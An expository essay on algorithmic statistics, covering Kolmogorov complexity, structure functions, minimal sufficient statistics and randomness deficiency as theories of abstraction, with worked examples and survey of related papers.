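# Algorithmic sufficient statistics and Kolmogorov structure functions as theories of abstraction

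## Structure, noise and what an objective abstraction would be

Algorithmic statistics is a branch of information theory that studies how to divide the description of a single object into a regular part, its structure, and a random part, its noise. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed it in the early 1970s. The objects are finite strings of zeros and ones, which can represent anything stored in a computer file, such as a photograph, a novel or a table of measurements.

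Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) remark in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* that celestial mechanics accounts for centuries of planetary observations from the masses of the planets and their positions and velocities at one moment. It does not account for the last decimals of the recorded positions, which depend on the instrument and the weather. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, write such a record as a string pd, where p contains the laws of gravity and the settings for the particular observations, and d contains the measurement errors. An abstraction of the record would keep p and drop d. An astronomer can easily separate the two, but only because they already know the physics. A theory of abstraction needs a rule that separates them without that knowledge.

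### Information in a distribution

Claude Shannon's theory of 1948 starts from a random variable X, a quantity with a set of possible values and a probability p(x) for each. Its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x),

with logarithms to base 2. No uniquely decodable code can use fewer bits per outcome on average, and the best code comes within one bit of this figure. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses a race of eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of four outsiders, 1/64. Numbering the horses costs three bits a race. A code that gives the favourite one bit, the next horse two, and each outsider six costs two bits on average, which is exactly the entropy.

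Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Someone who learns only whether the favourite won gains one of the two bits, because the remaining uncertainty is zero half the time and two bits the other half, an average of one bit.

Both quantities are properties of the distribution. A source that can emit only two different messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however long and intricate they are. Kolmogorov thought this approach suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but could not see how to apply it to the information in a novel.

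Statisticians had a notion of the relevant part of the data before Shannon. A statistic is any function of the data, and Ronald Fisher called a statistic "sufficient" if it keeps everything relevant. More precisely, a statistic is sufficient for a family of distributions if, once its value is fixed, the data have the same distribution under every member of the family. For n independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the number of ones is sufficient, because every arrangement of a given number of ones is equally likely whatever the bias. The number of ones immediately followed by another one is not sufficient. In Shannon's terms, a sufficient statistic has as much mutual information with the unknown parameter as the whole data set. A minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic, so it contains nothing superfluous.

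The count of ones is a reasonable abstraction of a binary string only if we have already assumed that independent coin tosses produced it. A string of five hundred ones followed by five hundred zeros has the same count as a jumbled string with five hundred of each, and the difference between the two strings is irrelevant under the distributions that describe independent tosses.

### Information in one string

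In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a measure of information that needs no probability distribution. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A string of ten thousand ones has low complexity because a program needs little more than the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. The first million binary digits of π have low complexity for the same reason. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. A string's complexity given its own mirror image is only a few bits, however long the string is. The information that two strings share is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), where K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair.

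The two theories roughly agree on averages when the source is simple. If a computable distribution generates the strings, their expected complexity K is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the distribution, plus a constant.

K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A LISP programmer can put a Java compiler, written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program for x and get the same output. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most the fixed number of bits needed to encode the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction, and for any two universal languages the difference is bounded by a constant that does not depend on x. Because of this result, the invariance theorem, Grünwald and Vitányi call complexity "an objective attribute of the described object alone".

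That overstates the case a little, because the constant may be large, as Bédard concedes, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a string shorter than the compiler. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a survey for philosophers, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) accept that the theory is asymptotic and that a statement such as K(a) = b has little meaning on its own. K(x) is also uncomputable in general. A computer can run all programs in parallel and report ever shorter ones that print x, but no general method can determine when it has found the shortest.

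Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of length n but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one string in 2^c can be compressed by more than c bits. For c = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. Flipping a fair coin n times therefore almost always produces an incompressible string, whose shortest program is in effect a copy of the string.

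K(x) fails as a measure of structure because it is highest for sequences of coin tosses, which have no structure. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) describes K(x) as entangling contributions from meaningful structure and irreducible randomness. Intermediate values of K(x) don't measure structure either. Half a million zeros followed by half a million coin tosses have a complexity of about 500,000 bits. A million-bit file of computer code might have the same complexity, even though it has far more structure.

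### A description in two parts

Kolmogorov's remedy was to split the description of x into two parts. The first part is a model, a finite set S of strings that contains x. The second part is the position of x in a list of the members of S, which takes log |S| bits. The two-part code has length K(S) + log |S|. It cannot be shorter than K(x) by more than a constant, because the two parts together form a program for x.

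Semenov and colleagues explain the idea with a coin that lands on one twice as often as on zero. Suppose 1,000 tosses give 333 zeros. The first part of the code uses about ten bits to describe the structure, which is the coin's bias, by stating the number of zeros. The second part uses about 913 bits to describe the noise, which is the order of the tosses, by picking out the actual sequence from all sequences with that many zeros. The total is about 75 bits shorter than a plain copy of the string, and for nearly every sequence this coin produces, no program does much better.

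The set of all thousand-bit strings also contains x and is even simpler, but specifying the position of x within it takes 1,000 bits, and the model does not capture the bias. The set whose only member is x is the opposite extreme. Specifying the position takes no bits, and the total is K(x), the shortest possible description length. This set is useless as an abstraction, however, because the model includes every random detail of the tosses. Mere brevity is therefore not enough to choose a model. The further rule is to take the simplest model among those whose two-part code is about as short as K(x), and that model is called the minimal sufficient statistic. *Orbits as Strong Models* (2026) still begins with a finite set as the explanation and treats the position of x within it as noise.

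The rule also gives a sensible answer for a fair coin, which is the model "all strings of length n". This model compresses nothing, but Semenov and colleagues defend it because it is simple and the code based on it is almost always close to optimal. Nobody can prove that the code is close to optimal for a given sequence, because K is uncomputable, but anyone who finds a short description of the sequence proves that it is not.

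"About as short" needs a tolerance. A program can print a pair of strings x and y by running the shortest program for x and then a program that derives y from x. Unless programs mark their own end, the combined program must also specify where the first one stops, which takes a multiple of log n bits for strings of length n. The chain rule, K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), therefore holds only up to a logarithmic error term, as do most theorems in the field. For a string of a million bits, log n is about 20. Within this tolerance, a finite set can replace a computable probability distribution, so theorems about sets also cover distributions.

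### Kolmogorov's talks and Koppel's sophistication

Kolmogorov never published a paper on two-part descriptions, but the Moscow Mathematical Society printed a short abstract of the talk he gave there on 16 April 1974, "The complexity of algorithms and the objective definition of randomness". In it he assigned each string a curve, now known as the structure function, which gives the log-size of the smallest model that contains the string and has complexity at most k. Having no simple description, he wrote, makes a string random only "in the negative sense". A string is random in the positive, probabilistic sense if, from some fairly small k onwards, the curve falls by just one bit for each bit added to k. Past that point, a more complex model only moves bits from the second part of the description into the first. The string from the biased coin is random in this positive sense, with the steady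 fall starting at a k of about ten bits.

Kolmogorov had probably presented the idea in June 1973, at an information theory symposium in Tallinn. The evidence is Terrence Fine's photograph of the talk, which shows the definition on the board, and some later accounts, which conflict. Thomas Cover's 1985 account matches the board, but Cover, Gacs and Gray (1989), in *Kolmogorov's Contributions to Information Theory and Algorithmic Complexity*, describe a function based on randomness deficiency, the number of bits by which a string falls short of a typical member of the set. In their illustration, the best set for the Mona Lisa would describe the painting up to its brush strokes. Semenov and colleagues wonder whether this account reads a later notion back into the talk. Kolmogorov did propose a definition in terms of typical members at a Moscow seminar in November 1981. Apparently nobody in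 the room knew of the structure function, so nobody asked him how the two were connected.

Moshe Koppel arrived at almost the same division in the 1980s. In *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, Koppel defines a string's "sophistication", a term from earlier work with Atlan, as the size of the structural part of its minimal description, and interprets it as the amount of planning that went into the string. Koppel's structural part is a program that halts on every input, whereas Kolmogorov's is a set. A 1988 version of the definition explicitly allows the two parts together to exceed the shortest description by a given number of bits. Constant strings and random strings both have low sophistication, although they are at opposite ends of the scale when measured by K(x).

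### Three senses of "objective"

The word "objective" in Kolmogorov's 1974 title can mean several things, and an abstraction may be objective in one sense but not in another.

An abstraction is *language-independent* if it stays the same when the describing language, or reference machine, changes. The invariance theorem guarantees this for K(x), up to a constant. It is much less clear whether it does so for the division between model and remainder, because a constant that is negligible relative to K(x) may be far larger than the model. In the biased coin example, the model takes about ten bits, which is shorter than any compiler.

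An abstraction is *distribution-independent* if it does not rest on an assumed probability distribution. The minimal sufficient statistic of a string meets this condition because its definition depends only on the string and the machine, whereas Fisher's sufficient statistic is defined only relative to a family of distributions.

An abstraction is *observer-independent* if different observers arrive at it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, which is that two agents can make identical predictions about everything they observe and still explain it by quite different hidden variables. The paper's example of a variable that avoids this problem is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. An observer can determine the temperature from any one of several distant chunks of the gas, and it accounts for everything the chunks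 have in common.

Cryptography shows that a regularity can be objective in some of these senses but not in others. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long output. A short program prints that output in any programming language, with no distribution assumed, so the regularity is independent of both language and distribution. But if strong generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture, an observer without the key cannot tell the output from coin tosses in any feasible time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that information depends on the observer. The reverse holds for the agents in Wentworth and Lorell, who can count on a translation between their hidden variables, but only because they already share a distribution over what they observe.

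Four views of abstraction differ on these demands. On the algorithmic view, the abstraction of an object is the minimal sufficient statistic of the single string that encodes it. On the natural-latents view, abstractions are found in what several random variables share. On the bounded-observer view, which Finzi and colleagues defend, how much structure a string holds depends on the observer's computing power. On the sceptical view, no split into structure and noise is objective. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) take this view in *Two Problems for Sophistication*.

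## The algorithmic view: the structure function and the minimal sufficient statistic

Most guarantees in statistics hold on average or with high probability, for data from a source of some stated kind. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi (2001), in *Algorithmic Statistics*, object that with video or sound nobody will ever observe more than a vanishing fraction of the possible outcomes, so a method can do well on average and still fail on the one recording someone has. They look instead for an "absolute" relation between a single data sample and a single model, without assuming a probability distribution over either.

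The algorithmic view measures how well a model fits a single string, which is a more sensible aim than finding the string's true source. Suppose a fair coin lands on zero 100,000 times in a row. A method that inferred a fair coin from this record would be right about the source, but Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, call it a bad method. The string 0101...01 is also a problem, because it has the proportion of ones that a fair coin should give, yet no coin of any bias is a believable source for it. With natural data, the true source is almost certainly missing from the statistician's list of models.

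### The curve and the sufficiency line

The candidate models for a string x are again the finite sets that contain it. Let K(S) be the length of the shortest program that prints a complete list of the members of S and then halts. Kolmogorov's structure function is

h_x(a) = min { log |S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ a }.

The number a is the maximum length, in bits, of the model's description. The value h_x(a) is the number of bits needed to identify x within the smallest set that contains x and can be described in at most a bits. Increasing a allows more sets, so the curve never rises. It reaches zero when a is large enough to describe the set {x}, which takes K(x) bits plus a constant.

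Since no two-part code is shorter than K(x) by more than a constant, the curve stays on or above the straight line

L(a) = K(x) − a,

apart from that constant. This is the sufficiency line, and it falls by one bit for every bit of budget. Where the curve touches the line, some model has a two-part code as short as the shortest program for x, and that model is a sufficient statistic. The leftmost point of contact gives the minimal sufficient statistic. Its complexity is the number of bits of structure in x, and the log of its size is the number of bits of noise. To the left of this point the models are too crude and miss structure. To the right, every extra bit of model describes a piece of noise, which is what statisticians mean by overfitting.

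A sufficient statistic S has two further properties. First, the string x is a typical member of S. Even given the full list of S, no description of x can be appreciably shorter than log |S| bits, since otherwise x would have a program shorter than its shortest one. Second, given the shortest program for x, a constant number of extra bits is enough to produce S. The model therefore contains almost no information from outside x, which is perhaps the best argument for regarding it as an abstraction *of the object*.

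The set {x} passes both tests, although it keeps all the noise. Every string has such a set, so we learn nothing about x from the fact that {x} is sufficient. Gács and colleagues call it a poor explanation. Requiring minimality excludes it whenever a simpler statistic is also sufficient.

### A thousand bits with 250 ones

Let x be a string of 1,000 bits, of which 250 are ones in no particular order, so that x is about as hard to compress as a string with that many ones can be. Every program is given the string's length, 1,000, as an input that doesn't count toward the program's size. Four models of x are worth comparing.

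| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All strings with exactly 250 ones | about 10 | about 806 | about 816 |
| One of 2^100 equal blocks of the strings with 250 ones | about 110 | about 706 | about 816 |
| x alone | about 816 | 0 | about 816 |

Specifying an arbitrary count takes about ten bits because there are 1,001 possible counts. (Since 250 is a quarter of 1,000, a program given the length could specify it in fewer.) The index takes about 806 bits because there are about 2^806 ways to place 250 ones in 1,000 positions. The model in the third row comes from listing those arrangements in order, cutting the list into 2^100 blocks and keeping the block that contains x. Specifying the block adds 100 bits to the model's description and shortens the index by the same amount.

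The curve plots log-size on the vertical axis against budget on the horizontal axis. It starts at a height of 1,000, while the sufficiency line starts at 816. Within the first ten bits of budget, the curve drops to 806 and meets the line. Drawn to scale, this drop would look vertical. The curve and the line then descend together, one bit down for each bit across, until they reach zero at a budget of 816. Kolmogorov described this shape in 1974 as randomness in the positive sense. The minimal sufficient statistic is the set of strings with exactly 250 ones, and it contains ten bits of structure.

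Ten bits is also log 1,000, the size of the theory's logarithmic error term. The main theorems locate the curve only to within some multiple of log n, both horizontally and vertically, so they don't establish whether the cliff is at zero, ten or thirty bits. The error term could account for the cliff's apparent position, but it is far too small to account for the 184 bits saved over a plain copy.

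Longer strings don't help. In a string of a million bits with a quarter of them ones, the saving grows to about 189,000 bits, but specifying the count takes about 20 bits and the error term also grows to about 20 bits. For data of this kind, the theory establishes that a very simple model exists, but its measure of the amount of structure is zero, within the error. The measure can detect structure only if describing that structure takes many times log n bits.

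### Three ways to choose a model

Kolmogorov's curve rewards small sets. It isn't obvious that a small set is a good explanation, and the more natural demand is that x should be typical of the model. Randomness deficiency makes that demand precise:

δ(x|S) = log |S| − K(x|S).

Because short programs are scarce, K(x|S) is close to log |S| for most members x of S, so their deficiency is near zero. The string with 250 ones has a deficiency of about 184 in the set of all 1,000-bit strings, but near zero in the set of those with 250 ones.

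A string x with a small deficiency in S has every simple property that nearly all members of S share. Suppose a simple property holds for all but a fraction 2^−d of the members of S. If x lacked the property, we could describe x by its position among the exceptions, which takes d bits fewer than its position in S, so the deficiency of x would be about d. Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate this with a picture of rain that must be sent over a channel with limited capacity. The sender transmits only that it is a picture of rain, and the receiver places the drops at random. If the original was typical of such pictures, the substitute will serve as well.

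Deficiency also separates strings that Fisher's count of ones treats alike. Specifying five hundred ones followed by five hundred zeros by its index in the set of strings with 500 ones takes about 995 bits. But a program of a few bits prints the string, so its deficiency in that set is nearly 995 and the set is a very poor model for it. Gács and colleagues make the same point with the string 1010...10. They also relate Fisher's notion of sufficiency to the algorithmic one. If a family of distributions and a distribution over its parameter are both computable, then a computable function of the data that is sufficient in the probabilistic sense is also, with high probability, sufficient in an algorithmic sense adapted to the parameter. A converse also holds.

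There are now three quantities to minimise under a budget of a bits for the model. One is the size of the set, which gives h_x(a). The others are the total length of the two-part code,

λ_x(a) = min { K(S) + log |S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ a },

and the deficiency,

β_x(a) = min { δ(x|S) : S contains x and K(S) ≤ a }.

*Algorithmic Statistics and Kolmogorov's Structure Functions* (Vitányi, 2003) relates three ways of choosing a set that contains x to familiar methods. Choosing the smallest set is a form of maximum likelihood, since a uniform distribution on a smaller set gives x a higher probability. Choosing the set that gives the shortest two-part code follows the minimum description length principle, which statisticians use in practice. Choosing the set with the least deficiency gives the best fit, which is the actual goal.

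For decades, researchers wondered why Kolmogorov had picked the size of the set. Thomas Cover, who helped bring the idea into information theory, remembered spending "many long hours" on the motivation.

### Why the three choices agree

Vereshchagin and Vitányi solved the puzzle with the theorem that

β_x(a) = h_x(a) + a − K(x) = λ_x(a) − K(x),

up to logarithmic terms in both the budget and the value. In the drawing, h_x(a) + a − K(x) is the height of Kolmogorov's curve above the sufficiency line. By the theorem, this height equals the smallest deficiency that any model within the budget can achieve. At a budget near zero, the string with 250 ones has a curve at 1,000 and a line at 816, and the gap of 184 is its deficiency in the set of all strings.

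The quantities h_x(a) + a and λ_x(a) differ by at most a logarithmic term. If a model leaves m bits of the budget unused, we can cut its set into 2^m equal parts and keep the part that contains x. The model then grows by m bits and the index shrinks by m bits.

To connect these with deficiency, write the information in the pair (x, S) in both orders. By the chain rule, K(x) + K(S|x) = K(S) + K(x|S), up to logarithmic terms. Substituting this into the definition of deficiency gives

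K(S) + log |S| − K(x) = δ(x|S) + K(S|x).

The left-hand side is how many bits longer the two-part code is than the shortest program. The right-hand side splits this excess into poor fit and foreign information, which is information in the model that x does not supply. Neither term can be negative by more than the error, so if the excess is small, the model must fit well. Gács and colleagues had proved a version of this inequality in 2001, but they could not say how far the converse held.

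The obstacle is that a model can fit the data perfectly and still contain information unrelated to them. In an example adapted from theirs, we mark the positions of the 250 ones in the string x, along with 250 of its 750 zeros chosen at random. This gives a mask of 500 positions. Let A be the set of all strings whose ones fall only on marked positions. A has 2^500 members, and x is typical of it to within a few bits. But the mask takes about 995 bits to describe, so the two-part code is almost 1,500 bits long, compared with 816 for the shortest program. About 684 bits of the mask record the arbitrary choice of zeros, which has nothing to do with x. If the best-fitting models at some budget were all of this kind, a search for short codes would miss them.

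Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the foreign information in any model A for x, measured by r = K(A|x), can be removed without loss of fit.

- The string x must belong to roughly 2^r sets that are as simple as A and about the same size. If there were far fewer, one could pick A out of a list of them with fewer than r bits, given x.
- There are at most 2^K(A) sets as simple as A. Counting a string once for every set it belongs to, they have at most 2^K(A) · |A| members between them.
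- So at most 2^(K(A)−r) · |A| strings can belong to 2^r of the sets each, and x is one of these strings.
- Divide these strings into groups of size |A|. There are about 2^(K(A)−r) groups, so the number of the group that contains x takes only K(A) − r bits.

That group is the new model. It is as large as A, and its description is r bits shorter. The full proof has to form the groups while the programs are still running, because we can't tell in advance which will halt, but this adds only a logarithmic term. For the mask, removing 684 bits from 995 leaves about 311. The new set has at most about 2^500 members, so its two-part code is about 811 bits long. This differs from 816 by no more than the error term, so the point is back on the sufficiency line.

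The theorem guarantees that a smallest set or a shortest two-part code is a best fit, up to the error term, but a best fit need not be either, as the mask shows.

### Certainty in place of high probability

The theorem involves no probability distribution. It holds for every string and every budget, in Vitányi's words "in every case (and not only with high probability)", even when the true source is not among the models. Suppose the data are a small sample from a very complicated process and the budget is far too small to describe that process. No model within the budget fits well, but the data are still most typical of the smallest set the budget allows, and that set's distance from the sufficiency line measures how poorly it fits.

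The theorem guarantees a relation between the string and the set. It does not guarantee that the set describes the process that produced the string, nor is it meant to. If a fair coin lands on zero 100,000 times, the best model of that string does not describe the coin. The theorem also gives no way to compute the best model, since none of the three curves is computable. A partial search is still of some use, because finding a two-part code of L bits for x shows that the deficiency of x in that model, plus K(x), is at most about L.

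The guarantee also depends on using a plain index of log |S| bits as the second part of the code, even when x has a much shorter description within S. The plain index makes the code longer for a model that allows many strings unlike the data. Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate this with a string of n zeros and two models, a fair coin and a coin that always lands on zero. Given either model, a program of constant length prints the zeros, so fully compressing the second part leaves the two models tied. With the plain index, the second part takes n bits for the fair coin and none for the other coin.

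A model chosen in this way is also about as good a basis as any, at the same level of complexity, for predicting x bit by bit. Suppose a forecaster states a probability for each next bit and loses log 1/p bits when the bit that arrives had probability p. A forecaster who always states one half loses 1,000 bits on the string with 250 ones. The set of strings with 250 ones gives a better rule, in which the probability that the next bit is a one is the number of ones still to come divided by the number of positions left. A forecaster using this rule loses exactly log |S|, or about 806 bits. Conversely, any forecasting rule yields a set, which contains all the strings on which the rule would lose no more than it loses on x. The smallest loss achievable by a rule of complexity a is therefore h_x(a), up to logarithmic terms.

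Re-encoding a string by a simple reversible rule has little effect on its structure function. Let f be a computable rule that maps each string to a string so that every string is the image of exactly one string, such as reversing a string or swapping its zeros and ones. The structure functions of x and f(x) then agree to within about K(f) bits. An abstraction of a photograph should survive a simple change of file format, and it does if the change is a rule of this kind.

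The condition matters, because replacing x by its own shortest program, as Osamu Watanabe suggested, can remove the structure while keeping nearly all the information. The shortest program is incompressible, so it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length, and its curve falls to the sufficiency line almost at once, whatever the curve of x looked like. The invariance result does not cover this replacement, because the replacement is not computable and most strings are not the shortest program for anything.

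### Which curves occur

The string with 250 ones has about the simplest curve that a compressible string can have. Kolmogorov asked his student Leonid Levin what other curves were possible. By Levin's account, he proved that the curve could have essentially any shape, to within an error of about the square root of the budget, but never published the result. In 1987 Vladimir V'yugin published a similar theorem for the deficiency curve, restricted to budgets that are small compared with the length of the string.

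Vereshchagin and Vitányi extended the result to the whole range of budgets. The curve for a string of length n and complexity k must start no higher than n and reach zero at k. It must also fall by at least one bit per bit of budget, because one can always cut a set in half. For any curve that meets these conditions, there is a string of length n, with complexity close to k, whose structure function follows the curve with a margin of error of roughly the curve's own complexity. The match is within logarithmic terms if a short program can compute the curve, but it may be only rough if the curve is very jagged.

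The first step is to find a string whose curve is nowhere too low. A set is "too good" if its two-part code is shorter than the prescribed curve allows at that budget. Such a set S has fewer than 2^(n−K(S)) members. When programs mark their own end, the numbers 2^−K(S) sum to at most one over all sets, so the sets that are too good together contain fewer than 2^n strings. At least one string of length n is therefore in none of them, and we let x be the first such string in alphabetical order.

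It remains to show that the curve of x is nowhere much too high, so we need a suitable set for each budget a. We run all programs of up to n bits in parallel and cross out the members of every too-good set as soon as it appears. Meanwhile, we keep a candidate set of the prescribed size, made up of the first strings not yet crossed out, and replace it whenever all its members have been crossed out. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the set is replaced at most 2^(a+1) times. The final candidate set contains x, and the number of replacements, which takes about a bits to write down, is enough to identify the set.

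A permitted curve can stay far above the line for a long stretch and then drop to it within a few bits of added budget, turning a very poor fit into a perfect one. It can also drop in several steps. In the extreme case, a non-stochastic string, the curve reaches the line only when the budget is close to K(x), so no model much simpler than the string is sufficient.

The theorem about the three curves is nontrivial because some curves stay well above the sufficiency line over long ranges. A model on the line has no waste, so it automatically fits well and there is little to prove. The theorem's substantive result is that short codes and good fit also agree above the line.

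The result also addresses the complaint that K(x) does not measure structure. Among strings of the same length and complexity, the minimal sufficient statistic can take up any amount from close to zero bits to nearly all of K(x).

### Sets, distributions and functions

Finite sets look crude as models compared with the probability distributions that statisticians use, or with Koppel's structural part, which was a program that halts on every input. If each class of models divided structure from noise differently, the division could hardly be a property of the object.

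Any set S that contains x can be converted into a model in each of the other two classes. The uniform distribution on S gives x probability 1/|S|, so x has a code of log |S| bits. A function that returns the member of S at a given position produces x from an input of about log |S| bits. Both models have the same complexity as S, up to a constant.

The reverse direction requires a slightly longer description. Let P be a computable distribution, and let m be the whole part of log 1/P(x), which is the length of the code for x under P. The set of all strings with probability greater than 2^−(m+1) contains x, and it has fewer than 2^(m+1) members because their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. A program needs P and m to list this set, and specifying m takes a logarithmic number of bits. For a function, the set contains all its outputs on inputs of the same length as the one that produces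 x. A program can finish listing this finite set if the function halts on every input, and the only extra bits it needs are again those that specify a length.

The string with 250 ones shows that even a small disagreement between the two model classes can matter. One distribution first picks a count between 0 and 1,000, all equally likely, and then picks an arrangement with that many ones, all equally likely. Given the length, a constant number of bits describes this distribution. The code for x takes ten bits for the count and 806 for the arrangement, which is again 816 in total. The distribution is therefore a sufficient statistic with essentially no complexity, and the ten bits that were structure in the finite-set model are now noise. Converting the distribution back into a set makes them structure again, because the set's description must include the number 816. The two classes agree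 to within about ten bits, as the theory predicts, but those ten bits are all the structure the finite-set model found in this string.

A logarithmic discrepancy is negligible when the minimal sufficient statistic is much larger than log n. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi regards the agreement between such different model classes as evidence that the division between structure and randomness is not an artefact of the models allowed. Programs that may run forever on some inputs must be excluded, because they would make the division trivial. With that restriction, the amount of structure in a string hardly depends on whether the models are sets, distributions or functions. In particular, Kolmogorov's finite sets and Koppel's programs give the same amount, up to logarithmic terms.

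The agreement doesn't carry over to the models that statisticians ordinarily use. The family of all coin-tossing distributions is far more limited than the class of all computable distributions because it has no room for elaborate computation, but it also includes distributions outside that class, because a coin's bias may be a number that no program can compute. Vereshchagin and Vitányi therefore present their theorems as truths of a "platonic world" that can guide work on ordinary statistical models but don't apply to them directly. Gács and colleagues go further, accepting that algorithmic statistics applied without restriction gives little insight into what data mean, and that in practice one must first use background knowledge to choose which models to consider.

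## Levels and parts within a single object

The minimal sufficient statistic is a single model of a whole string. A physicist, however, may describe a gas at different levels, by its temperature or by the paths of its molecules, and a programmer describes a program in parts, by its functions. Researchers who accept the algorithmic view have extended it to levels and parts, still starting from a single string rather than an ensemble.

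### Drops in the curve as levels

Some structure functions reach the sufficiency line in several drops, like a staircase. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, Bédard and Bergeron (2022) interpret each drop as a new level of description.

Their definition follows the curve from small budgets to large ones. At every budget, they compare the shortest two-part code available with the code that uses the last model they adopted. If the shortest code saves more than a threshold, which is at most of order log n bits, they adopt its model. Otherwise they keep the old model and spend the extra budget on the first bits of the index of x. The adopted models are the "minimal partial models" S_1, S_2 and so on, with complexities a_1 < a_2 < ..., and the last is the minimal sufficient statistic. Data with several minimal partial models display emergence under this definition.

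Each partial model S_i can be computed from the data x, given only the model's complexity and log-size, by running all programs of the right length in parallel until one prints a set of that size containing x. The model therefore contains almost no information that isn't in x, so a drop of 3,000 bits lowers the randomness deficiency of x by 3,000 bits. Bédard and Bergeron take this reduction as the amount of understanding gained.

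The more complex models also contain much of the simpler ones. For any later model S_j,

K(S_i | S_j) ≤ a_i − a_{i−1},

up to a logarithmic term. Suppose three levels have complexities of 1,000, 1,200 and 5,000 bits. Someone who has the 5,000-bit model needs at most about 200 more bits to describe the 1,200-bit one. The bound is weak when neighbouring levels are far apart, but if the curve falls by more than the threshold within a single bit of budget, a logarithmic number of bits is enough.

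Physicists usually reach a coarser description by averaging, for instance over small regions of space, which sorts all possible states into classes. A partial model is a set chosen for x alone, so it doesn't classify other strings, and a simpler partial model need not contain a more complex one. *Orbits as Strong Models* studies a narrower class, the "strong" models, which a procedure that halts on every string can compute from x. Each strong model is essentially one class of a simple partition, so it comes with a classification of all other strings of the same length.

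Bédard and Bergeron use a simulated gas as their worked example. N particles start at pseudorandom sites on an L × L grid, each heading left, right, up or down. They move in straight lines, bounce off the walls and pass through one another. The data give the number of particles at each site for T time steps, but not their directions. With 1,000 particles on a 32 × 32 grid, the data for 1,000 steps take up about two million bits.

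One model contains the rules of motion and the values of L, N and T, and allows every possible starting arrangement. Its index only has to specify the start, which takes at most 12 bits per particle, ten for the site and two for the direction. The curve therefore drops from about two million bits to 12,000 or fewer. A more complex model includes the random number generator, and its index specifies only the seed. Further drops might reflect patterns in the seed, such as the programmer's preference for certain keys when typing it. Leaving T out of the model does not create a separate level if T is a random number, because every bit saved on the model has to be added to the index.

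Thermodynamics fits the same scheme. Suppose someone records the full state of a gas at widely spaced moments. Under the ergodic hypothesis, the gas spends equal time in all the states that its conserved quantities, such as energy, allow. The set of those states is then a sufficient statistic for the record, and the particular state at each moment is noise.

Bédard and Bergeron acknowledge that the staircase in the simulation is a conjecture, since the models they list give only upper bounds on an uncomputable curve. A construction in their own appendix suggests that the true curve has no such staircase. It uses the set of all strings that m-bit programs print within a time limit. This set has at most 2^m members, and describing it takes only m and the limit. The gas simulation is short and fast. If it runs for less than a billion steps, the limit adds about 30 bits to the model, and the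 two-part code is barely longer than the simulation program. A very simple model that contains nothing about particles or walls therefore does as well as the model with the random number generator. Both drops in the example merge into the first few dozen bits of the curve.

Late drops occur only in peculiar strings. The program that prints a model at a late drop runs for longer than nearly all other halting programs of its size. Its running time would therefore be enough to determine which shorter programs ever halt, which no general method can do. According to the proof that later models contain earlier ones, this halting information is also what the successive levels share. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) gives the general result that a string has a flat structure function if it shares little information with the halting sequence, which records which programs halt.

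Bédard and Bergeron concede that a universe 14 billion years old seems too young for such computations, and that natural systems may have only fairly shallow models. The staircase still appears if we draw up a list of physical models in advance, as the gas example in effect does. The levels then depend on the list, whereas the original definition needed only the string and a threshold.

### A simpler object in place of a set

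A finite set is an awkward abstraction of a photograph, since people usually want a simpler photograph. Shannon's rate-distortion theory deals with substitutes of this kind. It asks how few bits a message needs (the rate) if the average error, or distortion, must stay below a limit, and it takes the average over a known source. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, define a curve for a single string instead:

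r_x(δ) = min { K(y) : d(x,y) ≤ δ }.

Here y is the substitute and d is the distortion measure. Someone has to choose d, and that choice determines which features of x matter. For a sound file, a sensible measure would penalise the loss of inaudible frequencies only lightly.

Kolmogorov's structure function is the special case, with the axes swapped, in which the substitute is a set containing x and the distortion is the logarithm of the set's size. Another measure is Hamming distortion, the fraction of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. If a substitute y is within distance δ of x, then all the strings within δ of y form a finite set, called a "ball", that contains x, so y also gives a finite-set model of x.

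The main theorem about the structure function carries over, which surprised Vereshchagin and Vitányi. Under mild conditions on the distortion measure, the simplest ball of a given size that contains x is also the one in which x has the least randomness deficiency, up to logarithmic terms. Individual curves can again take almost any shape. For some strings, allowing a third of the bits to be wrong instead of a sixth barely shortens the description, and at one particular rate the error of the best substitute halves. These differences average out over a source, and Grünwald and Vitányi show that the expected structure function matches Shannon's curve.

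The theorem suggests a way to remove noise. Suppose x is a clean string y with a fraction δ of its bits flipped at random. The simplest string within distance δ of x is a good candidate for y because, with high probability, the ball around it is a sufficient statistic for x, so its differences from x look like random flips. This string need not equal y.

De Rooij and Vitányi tested this idea in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* by replacing K with the output length of a compressor they wrote, which is similar to bzip2. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, searched for substitutes with a short compressed length and low distortion. Runs took days or weeks on a desktop computer, so the objects had to be small.

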